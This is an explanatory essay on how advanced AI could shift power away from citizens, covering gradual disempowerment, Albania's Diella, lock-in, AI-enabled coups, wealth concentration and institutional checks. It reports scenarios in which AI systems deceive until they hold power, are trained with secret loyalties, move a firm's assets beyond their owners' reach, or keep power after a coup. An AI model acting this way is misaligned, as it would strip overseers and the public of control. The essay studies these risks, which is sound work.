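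In the last row, the experienced staff have left, the auditors rely on AI systems that use the same data, and switching the software off would cut off revenue. A new minister orders leniency. The software still has to meet a revenue target, so it classifies most first mistakes as repeated ones, and nobody in the office can work out why fines have hardly fallen.

A voter's choice can therefore stop affecting decisions while the software still only gives advice. Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar progression in lawmaking, in which politicians ask AI what to pass, then how to word it, then what the law already says. Reviewing the answers may require more AI.

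### What governments have handed over so far

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, said that an AI system called Diella would manage and award all public tenders, according to the Greek news report Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*. The government gave no details of how people would supervise it. Diella had begun that year as a virtual assistant that helped citizens and businesses obtain official documents online. The opposition called its appointment as a minister "ridiculous" and "unconstitutional", according to MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*.

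Diella received much less authority than the title suggests. The decree made Rama responsible, and MIR Online notes that the government would not delegate procurement to Diella alone. In *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, an undated notice from the Media and Information Agency, the economy minister still describes using AI in procurement as an aim for the autumn of the following year.

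In November 2026 Diella gave a video message presenting a new model of centralised procurement, according to 24 Orë's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*. On the same occasion, Rama announced a second system, Gjoni, which would soon handle a range of procurement processes. Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created* reported that he also said anyone with concerns would be able to check the process by hand, contrary to what the government had said at first. These reports don't show that Diella has ever awarded a contract without an official's approval.

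The people who build and run a system like Diella have personal interests, even though Rama had presented Diella as incorruptible because it has none. By Diella's first anniversary, the agency that developed it was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegation is unproven, but it illustrates how automating a decision can move influence from the officials who used to make it to the people who maintain the software.

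In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved an office that would use AI to help write laws and suggest amendments. The country's rulers still approve federal laws, and its partly elected federal council only advises them, so Emirati voters already had little influence over legislation. But the rulers could lose influence themselves if drafts became too long or complex for their own lawyers to assess.

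Both countries are at the drafting or advice stage of the tax office example, at least on the public evidence. A title or a video message is weak evidence of how much authority a government has delegated. Better evidence would include who sets the criteria for a tender, how often officials reject the software's recommendation, and whether a losing bidder can appeal to a person who can reverse the result.

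### Whether the loss could be permanent

Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become effectively irreversible, even though a government that regrets automating its tax office could hire staff and start again, at some cost. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, explains how an institution could be kept unchanged for much longer than a human lifetime. An earlier Cold Takes essay, *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, acknowledged that no in-depth report supported the idea of lock-in.

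Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. An institution's founders could then store their aims in great detail, for instance in AI minds that the founders had questioned about thousands of hard cases. Later generations could put new questions to these minds instead of arguing about what the founders meant, as they do with a written constitution.

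Digital copies can also be protected from decay. Suppose each stored copy of a piece of data has a 1% chance of being wrong, and a computer takes the majority answer. With three copies, the majority is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, and with five, about once in 100,000. The risk falls exponentially as the number of copies grows, as long as the errors are independent. Copies in one building could all burn together, so the institution would keep them in many places.

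An AI system that keeps learning might change its goals even if its data is kept intact. To guard against this, the institution could restart an original version for each difficult decision, or ask many versions with different experiences and follow the majority. Finnveden and his co-authors think this would probably work, but they are less certain of it than they are that the data could be preserved.

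Foreign invasion, the death of leaders, new technology and rebellion have all changed governments in the past. AI leaders would not age, but this might matter less than it seems. Finnveden and his co-authors cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would rule only about four years longer without ageing. Their point about rebellion, which is closer to the argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*, is that coups and revolutions often succeed because soldiers or officials withdraw their support. A regime with loyal AI systems in those roles would not need the support of human soldiers and officials.

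These claims are about what is possible, and the conditions are demanding. To last for millions of years, the institution would first need overwhelming economic and military power, for example because most of the world's major powers had agreed to create it. It would also need AI that reliably pursued the goals its founders chose. In gradual disempowerment, institutions drift away from what anyone chose, so the lock-in argument does not show that the drift would be permanent. Lock-in could still follow a long drift, because whoever controlled the main institutions by then could use the technology to keep things as they were, first for a few decades and later for a few centuries.

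Lock-in could leave voters with their power, since the same methods that could preserve a dictatorship could also preserve free elections. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that an institution could resist every source of change except a few approved ones, such as democratic voting.

### Who would gain, and who could stop it

Davidson accepts that most people could lose influence, but he doubts that everyone would. If wages disappeared, income would go to the owners of capital, who are people. Competition gives these owners no reason to let AI own assets, because they can let an agent make as much money as possible unsupervised and still keep the proceeds. Ministers and the heads of AI companies would also keep their positions. On this account, the likely result is extreme concentration of power, and he finds little in the paper to explain how the last few dozen powerful people would lose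 power.

Kulveit replied in the comments that a position can outlast the power that once came with it. Medieval kings had a large say in how taxes were raised and spent. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but he has almost no say in either. Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power peacefully. Parliament's side executed Charles I, James II was overthrown, and later monarchs gave up what remained partly because they had seen what happened to those who resisted. The example supports Kulveit's claim that formal power can become empty, but it is weak evidence that this happens peacefully.

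Davidson's second objection is that if developers learn to make AI truthful and loyal to its user, powerful people could ask it whether they were about to lose control, and it would tell them. Kulveit answers that a government's AI would probably serve the government as an institution, not the individuals in office. If it served the president personally, the country would be moving from a republic towards a dictatorship, and citizens and the rest of the state would resist. Davidson then asks why officials would not notice the problem and change the system's goals, and why an AI loyal to the state would not pursue the state's formal purpose of protecting its people.

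In the tax office, a loyal adviser could help the new minister find out why fines had not fallen. It would need access to the records and independence from the system it was checking, and the minister would need to want the answer. Davidson considers how this last condition could fail when he tries to make the best case for the paper. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, companies stop selling the kind that gives unwelcome warnings, and people treat the remaining critics as political opponents. He found this case more convincing than he had expected. But he still guesses that, if developers solve the technical problem of making AI loyal, the disempowerment of all humans is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disloyal AI.

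Davidson also thinks coordination may be easier than the paper assumes. Only a few states and a fairly small number of companies lead in AI, governments can regulate the companies, and rivals who deal with each other repeatedly have reasons to keep their promises. One of the paper's co-authors replied that cooperation creates a dispute over how to divide the gains, and that this dispute has no obviously correct answer. Leaders might also knowingly accept a bargain that makes them rich and powerful for a hundred years and leaves AI in charge afterwards. Davidson himself raises a problem of trust. Inspectors would have to examine a rival country's code and training data to verify its AI, and the rival might refuse because it suspected the inspectors' own AI of spying.

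The disagreement is partly about what counts as a loss of influence. Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake to keep people in charge of decisions that loyal and more capable AI would make better. The tax office shows how both sides could be right. Automated decisions there gave voters the most influence when ministers could change the rules, and none when ministers could not.

A slow process should also be easier to understand and correct, and Davidson argues that much of the work can therefore wait until better AI is available to help. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives a reason not to wait. Each reduction in human control may be so small that nobody notices it before people have given up their authority, and even for military systems, researchers still lack a formal definition of what to detect. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking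 the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, AI's share of GDP separate from labour and capital, and the complexity of legislation. Until researchers agree on such measures, it will be hard to tell whether the process has begun. One of Kulveit's co-authors believes that it has, and cites the race between AI developers as evidence.

Kulveit and colleagues propose requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting what AI may own, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect these measures to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopted them alone could fall behind those that did not. They also want AI delegates that could represent people's interests quickly enough to keep up with other AI systems. Such delegates would raise the same doubts about loyalty as the voting proxies that Schneier and Sanders describe. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge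 that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

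## The view that power goes to the owners of AI

Other writers expect AI systems to follow instructions, and worry about who will give them. If a few hundred people owned or commanded the machines that made most goods, ran the tax office and guarded the parliament building, they would have little need for other people. Elections could continue, as they do in the captured democracies that Acemoglu and Robinson describe, while a small group decided what governments did.

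### Why rulers and employers have needed other people

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) argue, like Kulveit and colleagues, that powerful organisations treat ordinary people well largely because they depend on them. They depend on people partly for money. States benefit from providing schools, roads and reliable courts because these make taxpayers more productive. Software companies have paid programmers high salaries, and even done their laundry, because good programmers were scarce. Powerful organisations also depend on people for security, since people can threaten their position by voting or rebelling.

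Once AI does people's jobs, governments and companies lose the financial reason to invest in people. Drago and Laine compare this to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil rather than on taxes from its people's work. An oil state's government needs a road from the oil field to the port, but a new school earns it almost nothing. Drago and Laine expect governments and companies that live on income from AI to neglect people in the same way, and call this the intelligence curse. It could be stronger than the oil version, because oil still takes some people to extract and eventually runs out. However, oil states have turned out as differently as Norway and Equatorial Guinea, so the comparison doesn't point to a single outcome.

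A common objection is that some jobs will always go to humans. Parents, for example, may never want a machine to teach their children. Drago and Laine answer that people would still want teachers, but the reason to fund schools would disappear. They suggest tracking the share of government revenue that comes from taxes on AI companies to tell whether the curse has begun. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average government's revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30% of Norway's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If taxes on AI companies reached shares like oil's, governments would have much less to lose when their citizens stopped earning.

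The security reason is harder to remove, because ministers still need people's votes even when they no longer need their taxes. Drago and Laine reply that a country which taxed its AI companies to pay everyone an income could fall behind countries that did not. This may be true, but they do not estimate how far. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, argue that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts. A government would no longer have to let people keep high earnings to encourage work, and voters tend to see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages.

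### How obedient AI could make a coup easier

Democracy might not last if a small group could overthrow it without help. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) starts from the fact that nobody has ever seized or held a country alone. A general who sends tanks to the capital needs crews who will drive them, and a president who cancels an election needs officials who will carry out the order. Any of them can refuse, delay or warn someone. AI systems that did this work and always obeyed would remove that obstacle.

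A plot is more likely to stay secret if it needs fewer people. Suppose each person involved has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 500 people then has less than a 1% chance of staying secret. The chance rises to about 60% with 50 people and about 95% with five.

A president could openly order that military AI obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could train a secret loyalty into systems that the army later buys. Or a few people could keep exclusive control of a system far better than any other at planning and hacking. All three routes require AI that already does the work of soldiers and officials, or that can defeat them. Someone trying to seize power with agents that can only write emails and move money would still have to persuade soldiers to help.

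A coup is deliberate, illegal and quick, whereas the intelligence curse develops slowly through lawful budget decisions, but the two could reinforce each other. A government that no longer needs taxpayers risks less by cancelling an election, and one that has automated its police has less to fear from the resulting protests.

Trammell and Patel think people could still keep some leverage. They argue that power may come from the ability to cause destruction as well as from doing necessary work, and that AI may spread this ability. They hope some arrangement could give everyone enough destructive power to demand a say in the laws, but not enough to devastate the world. In a comment under their essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* objected that a biological weapon endangers people far more than it endangers a state run by machines. If the threat did work, the state would have a reason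 to want fewer people or to control them more tightly. The objection is persuasive, and leverage of this kind would also be a poor basis for democracy, since it would give the most influence to whoever was most willing to kill.

### What happens to wages when machines replace workers

The economic side of the argument concerns the capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of assets rather than workers. Trammell and Patel say it has been between 20% and 40% in developed countries for most of recorded history, though one measure for American business has recently reached 44%.

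Trammell and Patel argue that it has stayed in that range because machines have needed workers, so extra machines are of little use without more people to run them. When the rich buy more machines, each machine earns less and each worker becomes more valuable, so wages rise and the gap between owners and workers narrows. Trammell and Patel compare the owners to people who sell water in a desert. Any one of them can earn more by digging another well, but if they all keep digging, the price falls so far that together they earn less.

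The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate indefinitely unless war or redistribution interrupts the process. Saving alone can cause this only if machines can easily replace workers. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that found capital does not readily replace labour, at least in the United States. They think he will be right about the future, because robots that can do every job will stay useful as their number grows.

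Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) sets out this case formally. According to the summary in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Restrepo assumes that AI will eventually do all "bottleneck" tasks, meaning those that are essential for growth. Today labour and computing multiply each other's output, but once AI can do all the bottleneck tasks, the two outputs are added together instead. If people produce 100 units a year, labour's share is 50% when machines also produce 100, 9% when they produce 1,000, and 1% when they produce 10,000, though workers earn 100 in every case. In Restrepo's model, total wages never fall below their level before AGI, even though labour's share of income approaches zero.

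This contradicts the bleakest passages of *The Intelligence Curse*, in which many people cannot earn enough to live on. Economic models differ on the level of wages, and wages collapse in the one that Kulveit and colleagues use. But the political worry still applies under Restrepo's more optimistic assumptions. When wages are 1% of national income, a tax on them cannot pay for a government, and a general strike stops 1% of output.

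*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that labour's share of income depends heavily on whether machines can do everything. It models output as Y = A·X_c^(1−β)·X_p^β, where X_c is mental work and X_p is physical work, and assumes that people must still do one essential physical task. Labour's share then settles at β, however much mental work machines do. If β is 0.2, workers keep a fifth of national income indefinitely. The share is constant because of the equation's form, and it can drift in more general versions. Trammell and Patel would also doubt that any such task could remain impossible for machines, because rising wages would make it more and more profitable to develop a machine that could do it.

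*Some Simple Economics of AGI* describes a different lasting role for people, who would decide what AI should do, check the results and accept liability for them. Without this checking, measured output could grow while much of it was worthless. This role would keep some people necessary, but it would protect most people only if checking took a great many of them. A firm that profits from cheap output has a reason to employ as few checkers as it can.

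### How wealth concentrates

A rising capital share matters less if everyone owns capital. In the United States, about a quarter of people have no wealth or are in debt. Trammell and Patel report that, as of 2023, the wealthiest 1% held 54% of the public shares owned by American households, while the poorest half held 1%. Much of poorer households' wealth is housing, and ordinary houses don't help produce chips, robots or electricity.

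The gap would then grow if some people saved more than others. Suppose a group has wealth W, earns a return r on it, has no other income, and saves a share s of what it earns. Its wealth grows by s·r·W a year, which gives

W(t) = W(0)·exp(s·r·t).

If two groups earn the same return and save shares s₁ and s₂, dividing one equation by the other gives the ratio of their wealth:

W₁(t)/W₂(t) = [W₁(0)/W₂(0)]·exp((s₁ − s₂)·r·t).

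The ratio doubles every ln 2/((s₁ − s₂)·r) years. If one group saves 90% of its returns and the other saves 50%, the ratio doubles in about 17 years at a return of 10%, and in about 6 years at a return of 30%.

Both groups get richer in absolute terms. After 50 years at 10%, the lower savers have about 12 times their original wealth and the higher savers about 90 times. The lower savers can still lose political influence, because each side's money counts against the other's in a political contest. Somebody who cares only about living standards might see little wrong with this.

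Wages slow this divergence because people with few assets can save out of their pay, but unequal returns speed it up. If the higher savers earned 12% and the others 10%, the ratio would double in 12 years instead of 17. Trammell and Patel expect the rich to earn higher returns because they can afford better advice and can invest in companies that do not yet sell shares to the public. These companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

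In the past, heirs have often spent their family's fortune, and people without one have built new fortunes through work and talent. If AI founded and managed companies, few people could still build fortunes this way. Trusts that forbid heirs to spend the capital could preserve existing fortunes, and a family that did spend its fortune would have almost no way to earn it back.

### What a tax on returns would change

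A tax at rate τ on everyone's returns reduces r to r(1 − τ), so the ratio takes 1/(1 − τ) times as long to double. The table uses the same savings rates, 90% and 50%, and assumes the state spends the revenue without giving any of it to either group.

| Annual return | Years to double with no tax | With a 25% tax on everyone | With a 50% tax on everyone | With a 44% tax on the higher savers only |
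|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 35 | 46 | 69 | never |
| 10% | 17 | 23 | 35 | never |
| 30% | 6 | 8 | 12 | never |

A flat tax therefore only slows the divergence. To stop it, the tax has to fall more heavily on those whose wealth is growing faster. If the higher savers are taxed at about 44%, they keep 56% of their returns and save nine tenths of that. They then save about half of their original return, as the other group does.

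The result also depends on how the state uses the tax revenue. If it splits the revenue from a flat 50% tax equally between groups of the same size, and each group saves its usual share of the payment, the wealth ratio settles at 3 to 1. Whether people would get such payments is a political decision, and the owners would have a lot of money to spend on influencing it.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a highly progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. The tax would have to be worldwide because robot factories could operate almost anywhere. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and, when one raises its tax, puts all new investment in the other. The low-tax country would have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one after about eight years at a 5% return, or about a year and a half at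 30%. The country that attracted the most capital might also grow too powerful for the others to punish.

Even if every country adopted such a tax, it would reduce investment, and when machines build more machines, less investment today means fewer machines in every later year. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) therefore treat taxing autonomous AGI as a harvesting problem, like deciding how many fish to take from a lake that has to restock itself. In their analysis, the right tax rate depends on how heavily people discount the future.

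In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) questions two claims in Trammell and Patel's essay, that labour's share will go to zero and that a global tax is then the only remedy. He also complains that the essay makes it hard to keep track of separate questions, such as how fast equipment wears out and who really pays a tax. Accounting for wear alone would lengthen the doubling time in the example from four years to 17. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that the graphics chips used for AI lose 30% of their value each year, so chips that brought in 40% a year would give a return of only about 10%.

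### Whether AI tends towards monopoly

How many people end up with this power depends partly on whether one company could supply most of the world's AI. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve it more cheaply than two could. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, conclude that the market for the most capable AI models tends toward natural monopoly.

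The usual argument is that training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap, so the largest supplier has the lowest average cost. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. Data could add to the advantage if a popular product collects more information from its users, improves faster and attracts still more users. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) points out that parts of the supply chain are already controlled by one or a few firms. A cloud company that also makes models could favour them over its customers' models, according to the LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*.

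Goldstein and Salib (2026) reply in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that a high fixed cost deters rivals only if it is large compared with the market. They estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion and that running OpenAI's models costs around $5 billion a year, while the company's revenue in 2025 was more than $13 billion. They also doubt that user data still matters much. Developers now improve models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Good problems are scarcer than users' conversations, and OpenAI found that training too heavily on users' preferences made a model flatter people.

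Goldstein and Salib's main argument is that other companies follow close behind the leaders. They say developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, consistently match what the best models could do six months earlier. In late 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model for just over $5 million, and V3 was far better than GPT-4. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that this figure leaves out the research that made the training so cheap. They also cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every eight months. They argue that railway monopolies would not have lasted long if the cost of laying track had fallen that fast in the nineteenth century.

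But the cost of staying near the front is rising. The research group Epoch AI found in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs was doubling every eight months. If both trends hold, a model six months behind the leader costs about 35% as much to train as the leader's newest one, and a model a year behind costs about 12%. When the leader spends $10 billion, a company six months behind still needs $3.5 billion.

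Investment figures from early 2026 can support either side. In February, OpenAI announced a $110 billion funding round and Anthropic announced one of $30 billion. Both companies began as small challengers to Google, so investors will evidently back newcomers against a rich incumbent. But few newcomers could raise that much, and some of the money came from established technology companies. Barnett (2026) finds little basis so far for antitrust action, because the large platforms compete with one another and with specialised developers.

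For now, prices support Goldstein and Salib's argument. OpenAI charged $1.25 for a million units of input text with GPT-5, an eighth of what it had charged for its weaker predecessor o3. Six months is a short time to enjoy high prices, but it may be long enough for the group in the coup scenario to take power with a system that nobody else has. Goldstein and Salib's argument also covers only AI models, and they accept that the markets for chips and cloud computing look more concentrated.

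Even strong competition between AI companies would not by itself spread wealth widely. Goldstein and Salib imagine a 2045 economy that produces $672 trillion a year, in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion but keep only 1% of it as profit. Most of the gain goes to everyone else, and wealth may be more equal than it is today. But they note that a chip maker with little competition could capture the gain instead. The calculations about saving and returns don't depend on a monopoly either, because even if a thousand competing firms own the robots, the income goes to shareholders, who may be few. Goldstein and Salib also describe the four companies as "immensely powerful" despite their low profit margins, which is plausible because each could refuse service to a large part of the economy.

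### Whether the owners would stay in charge

People who hold this view and people who expect gradual disempowerment can agree about all of these trends but disagree about who ends up in control. Davidson expects a few powerful people to be in control. Drago and Laine are less sure, and write that the powerful will probably be human "at least for a while".

The co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* who commented on Trammell and Patel's essay expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. The argument is that rapid change creates new kinds of assets, and investors cannot buy a little of everything because they cannot tell what the new assets are worth. AI systems would be able to value them, so they would end up with the assets that grow fastest. For example, if such assets started at 1% of all capital and grew by 50% a year while everything else grew by 10%, they would make up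 half of the total in about 15 years.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't determine who owns the new assets. As long as AI systems cannot own property, the assets must belong to people or to companies, which people own. The same lack of information could equally enrich a few founders and private investors, as Trammell and Patel expect. The human share could approach zero only if the law let AI own property, or if the owners lost control of assets they still legally owned.

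The second possibility is easier to imagine. Arbel and colleagues note that agents already make many decisions that no human reviews, and that they can pursue goals that differ from those of their makers and users. In the AI-run companies they propose, a human owner gives an AI manager a digital certificate that authorises the company's actions, and the manager can pass limited powers on to other AIs. The owner can restrain the manager by withdrawing the certificate, but only if the owner knows when to do so. Profits are a poor warning sign, because a manager could pay generous dividends for years while moving the firm's contracts, data and computing beyond the owner's reach.

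People who seized power with AI would be especially exposed to this risk. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* observed that they would have to trust the AI to take over a country and could not easily use other people to control it. If the AI handed power to the plotters afterwards, that would be some evidence that its developers had made it obedient. If it kept power, the plotters would already have removed the soldiers and officials who might have stopped it.

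## The view that institutions and slow adoption keep AI subordinate

The views so far mostly assume that once AI can do a job well and cheaply, somebody will give it the job and the authority that goes with it. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor question that assumption. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, but over decades, which would give companies, courts and governments time to decide how much power to give it. They offer this both as a prediction and as advice on how to treat AI.

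### Why capability is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to change one's environment. An agent might write a better budget than the finance minister, but it has no power over public spending until somebody gives it access to the accounts and treats its figures as binding. For people to lose control, AI would first have to gain power as its capabilities grew, and then use that power against people's interests. Much safety research tries to prevent the second step by giving AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing, but want to prevent the first step by stopping that growth from giving AI power.

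They expect organisations to do much of this out of self-interest, by trying a system on minor decisions before trusting it with important ones. Suppose an owner tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. The owner would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

Trials like this catch clumsy systems better than deceptive ones, because a system that behaved well only until it had power would pass them all. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They consider it an engineering problem, since developers can examine a model's internal workings and many other safeguards do not depend on its honesty. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's rebuttal of their essay, argues that such control is not enough unless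 the AI also has the right goals. The dispute matters much more for an agent that guards a power grid, where the first failure could be a disaster, than for one that approves travel expenses.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not do much better than teams of trained forecasters with simple tools at forecasting political events. In chess, fast calculation decides the game, so a player with a computer can hardly do better than copy its moves. Elections depend more on chance, so these teams may already be close to the best possible accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests, which is harder than getting them to agree with a claim or give to charity.

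Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they have reached the limit of forecasting skill. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that they mean people using all their tools, including AI, not unaided brains. This makes the prediction easier to defend but less reassuring. If a team forecasts well only because it follows an AI's advice, its members are in much the same position as the chess player.

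### From invention to adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages: researchers invent AI methods, developers build products that use them, a person or firm decides to adopt a product, and its use spreads more widely, which may require new laws and habits. In a World Bank presentation, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan illustrates the first three stages with a language model, a code editor built on it, and people who use such tools to make simple apps.

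Different obstacles slow each stage. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades, because mistakes on real roads are dangerous and developers could expand their trials only gradually. Products can also fail outside the laboratory. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool to predict sepsis, which had seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis.

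Even when a product works, an organisation may have to change before it benefits. Electricity did little to raise productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came when factory owners rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Individuals can adopt a new tool faster, but often use it only a little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, yet it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

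AI is adopted most slowly where decisions matter most. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, for example to assess criminal or insurance risk, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods. If governments are equally cautious, as Albania's was in practice with its AI minister, agents will gain authority there long after they can do the work.

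### How the speeds compare

The research organisation METR measures the length of task an agent can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, at a little over five hours. METR later put Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, at 16 hours or more, but warned that its set of tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. The length of task agents could complete had roughly tripled in less than half a year.

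Firms moved much more slowly. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026, in answer to the same question, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). The share will pass 50% in a little under five years if it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, or in just under three if it keeps growing by the same proportion.

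The two measures are not directly comparable. An agent that succeeds half the time would complete ten such tasks in a row only about once in a thousand attempts. With a 99% success rate, it would complete all ten about 90% of the time. Few firms would hand over important work to an agent that fails half the time, so being able to do longer tasks does not automatically give agents more authority. The Census figure is also limited, because it counts a firm that drafts emails with a chatbot the same as one whose agents do all its purchasing.

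Law can be even slower. The table compares several processes with the growth in task length over the same time, first at the recent doubling time of about four months, then at METR's 2019 to 2025 average of about seven months.

| Process | Time it took | Growth in task length if it doubles every four months | Growth if it doubles every seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| States ratify the US amendment lowering the voting age to 18 (1971) | 100 days | 1.8 times | 1.4 times |
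| US firms' use of AI rises from 18% to 22% (2025–26) | 8 months | 4 times | 2.2 times |
| The EU's AI Act goes from proposal to entry into force (2021–24) | 39 months | about 900 times | about 50 times |
| States ratify the US amendment limiting presidents to two terms (1947–51) | 47 months | about 3,500 times | about 100 times |

Growth may well slow before it reaches the larger figures, but even the slower rate would leave lawmakers regulating very different systems from those they first debated. Laws also take time to apply after they pass. The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). That is more than six and a half years after the Act was proposed.

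Slow legal change also protects people's formal power. Amending the US constitution normally requires the approval of two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states, and no technical breakthrough can change those requirements. If a constitution reserved votes and offices for human beings, agents could not acquire them quickly. De facto power lacks this protection, because a company can give an agent control of its accounts in an afternoon.

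Narayanan and Kapoor would add that many of the necessary rules already exist. A law against fraud or unsafe medical devices applies whether or not the offender used AI, so regulators can often act without a new statute.

### How each check would work

Suppose a bank replaces its loan officers with an agent and saves £5 million a year. The agent wrongly refuses some applicants, including a newspaper that has criticised the bank's owners, and these refusals cause £20 million of harm a year. (The figures are illustrative.)

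Liability would make the bank pay for the harm. If every victim won full compensation, the bank would lose £15 million a year by using the agent and would have to correct or abandon it. But if victims recovered only a tenth of their losses, the bank would pay £2 million and still gain a net £3 million. Liability therefore deters the bank only if victims recover more than a quarter of their losses, which is difficult when they cannot see why the agent refused them.

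A regulator that can revoke the bank's licence has a stronger threat, because the bank could lose its whole lending business over harms too small for individual lawsuits. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the self-driving company Cruise, which fell behind its more cautious rival Waymo partly because it lost its licence. The threat is less credible against a bank that half the country depends on.

The regulator also needs evidence, and audits can provide it. If one refusal in a thousand punishes a critic of the bank, an auditor who examines 500 refusals at random has about a 39% chance of finding at least one such case. With 3,000 refusals the chance is about 95%, as long as the auditor can recognise the case. Monitoring is continuous and can, for example, alert staff when refusals suddenly rise in one trade. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer these methods to having a person approve every decision. They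 think either the person would end up approving everything automatically or the firm would lose business to a less careful rival.

Courts can order a bank to hand over its records, reverse a refusal and pay damages. They can often also require a public body to give reasons for its decision. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that the rules on delegation, reasons and judicial review are still written for human officials. A judge can question an official about a decision, but an AI agent may give a plausible explanation that does not match how it reached the result. People who lose a case or an election also need a procedure simple enough for them to see that they lost fairly.

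A single applicant cannot tell whether the bank is punishing its critics, but a consumer group or newspaper could collect a thousand refusals and find the pattern. An opposition party would then have a reason to publicise it and promise to change the law. Agents could make the pattern cheaper to find by reading every refusal letter for a charity with two employees, although the bank could afford many more agents to defend itself.

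Finally, the bank can switch the agent off without anyone's permission, because it owns the agent. It can make this easier by giving the agent only the passwords it needs, making its actions reversible and setting limits that stop it automatically. Stock exchanges adopted similar automatic stops after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part. But once the bank has dismissed its loan officers, switching off the agent also stops its lending. And if the bank's owners want the agent to punish their critics, they have no reason to stop it from doing so.

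This view is therefore compatible with the one about powerful owners. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that if AI is a normal technology, risks such as concentrated power, mass surveillance and democratic decline matter far more than a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. An owner's ability to switch off an AI protects only the owner, so everyone else depends on the other checks.

### Dividing power among four actors

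Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues reject the idea that advanced AI is just a tool, but they too rely on institutions to restrain it. They blame much of the confusion in AI law on lawmakers treating AI as something familiar, such as a product, an online platform or infrastructure. In the bank's case, product rules mainly cover whether the lending software was safe when it went on sale, and data protection law lets each refused customer object. Neither is well suited to deciding whether one company's model should set lending standards for most of a country's banks.

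They would apply separation of powers and federalism to four actors: people, the state, enterprises and certain advanced AI systems. Each would limit the others, and several authorities would share regulation. In lending, for example, an agent could be allowed only to assess applications, while a human tribunal would hear appeals and an elected legislature would set the rules.

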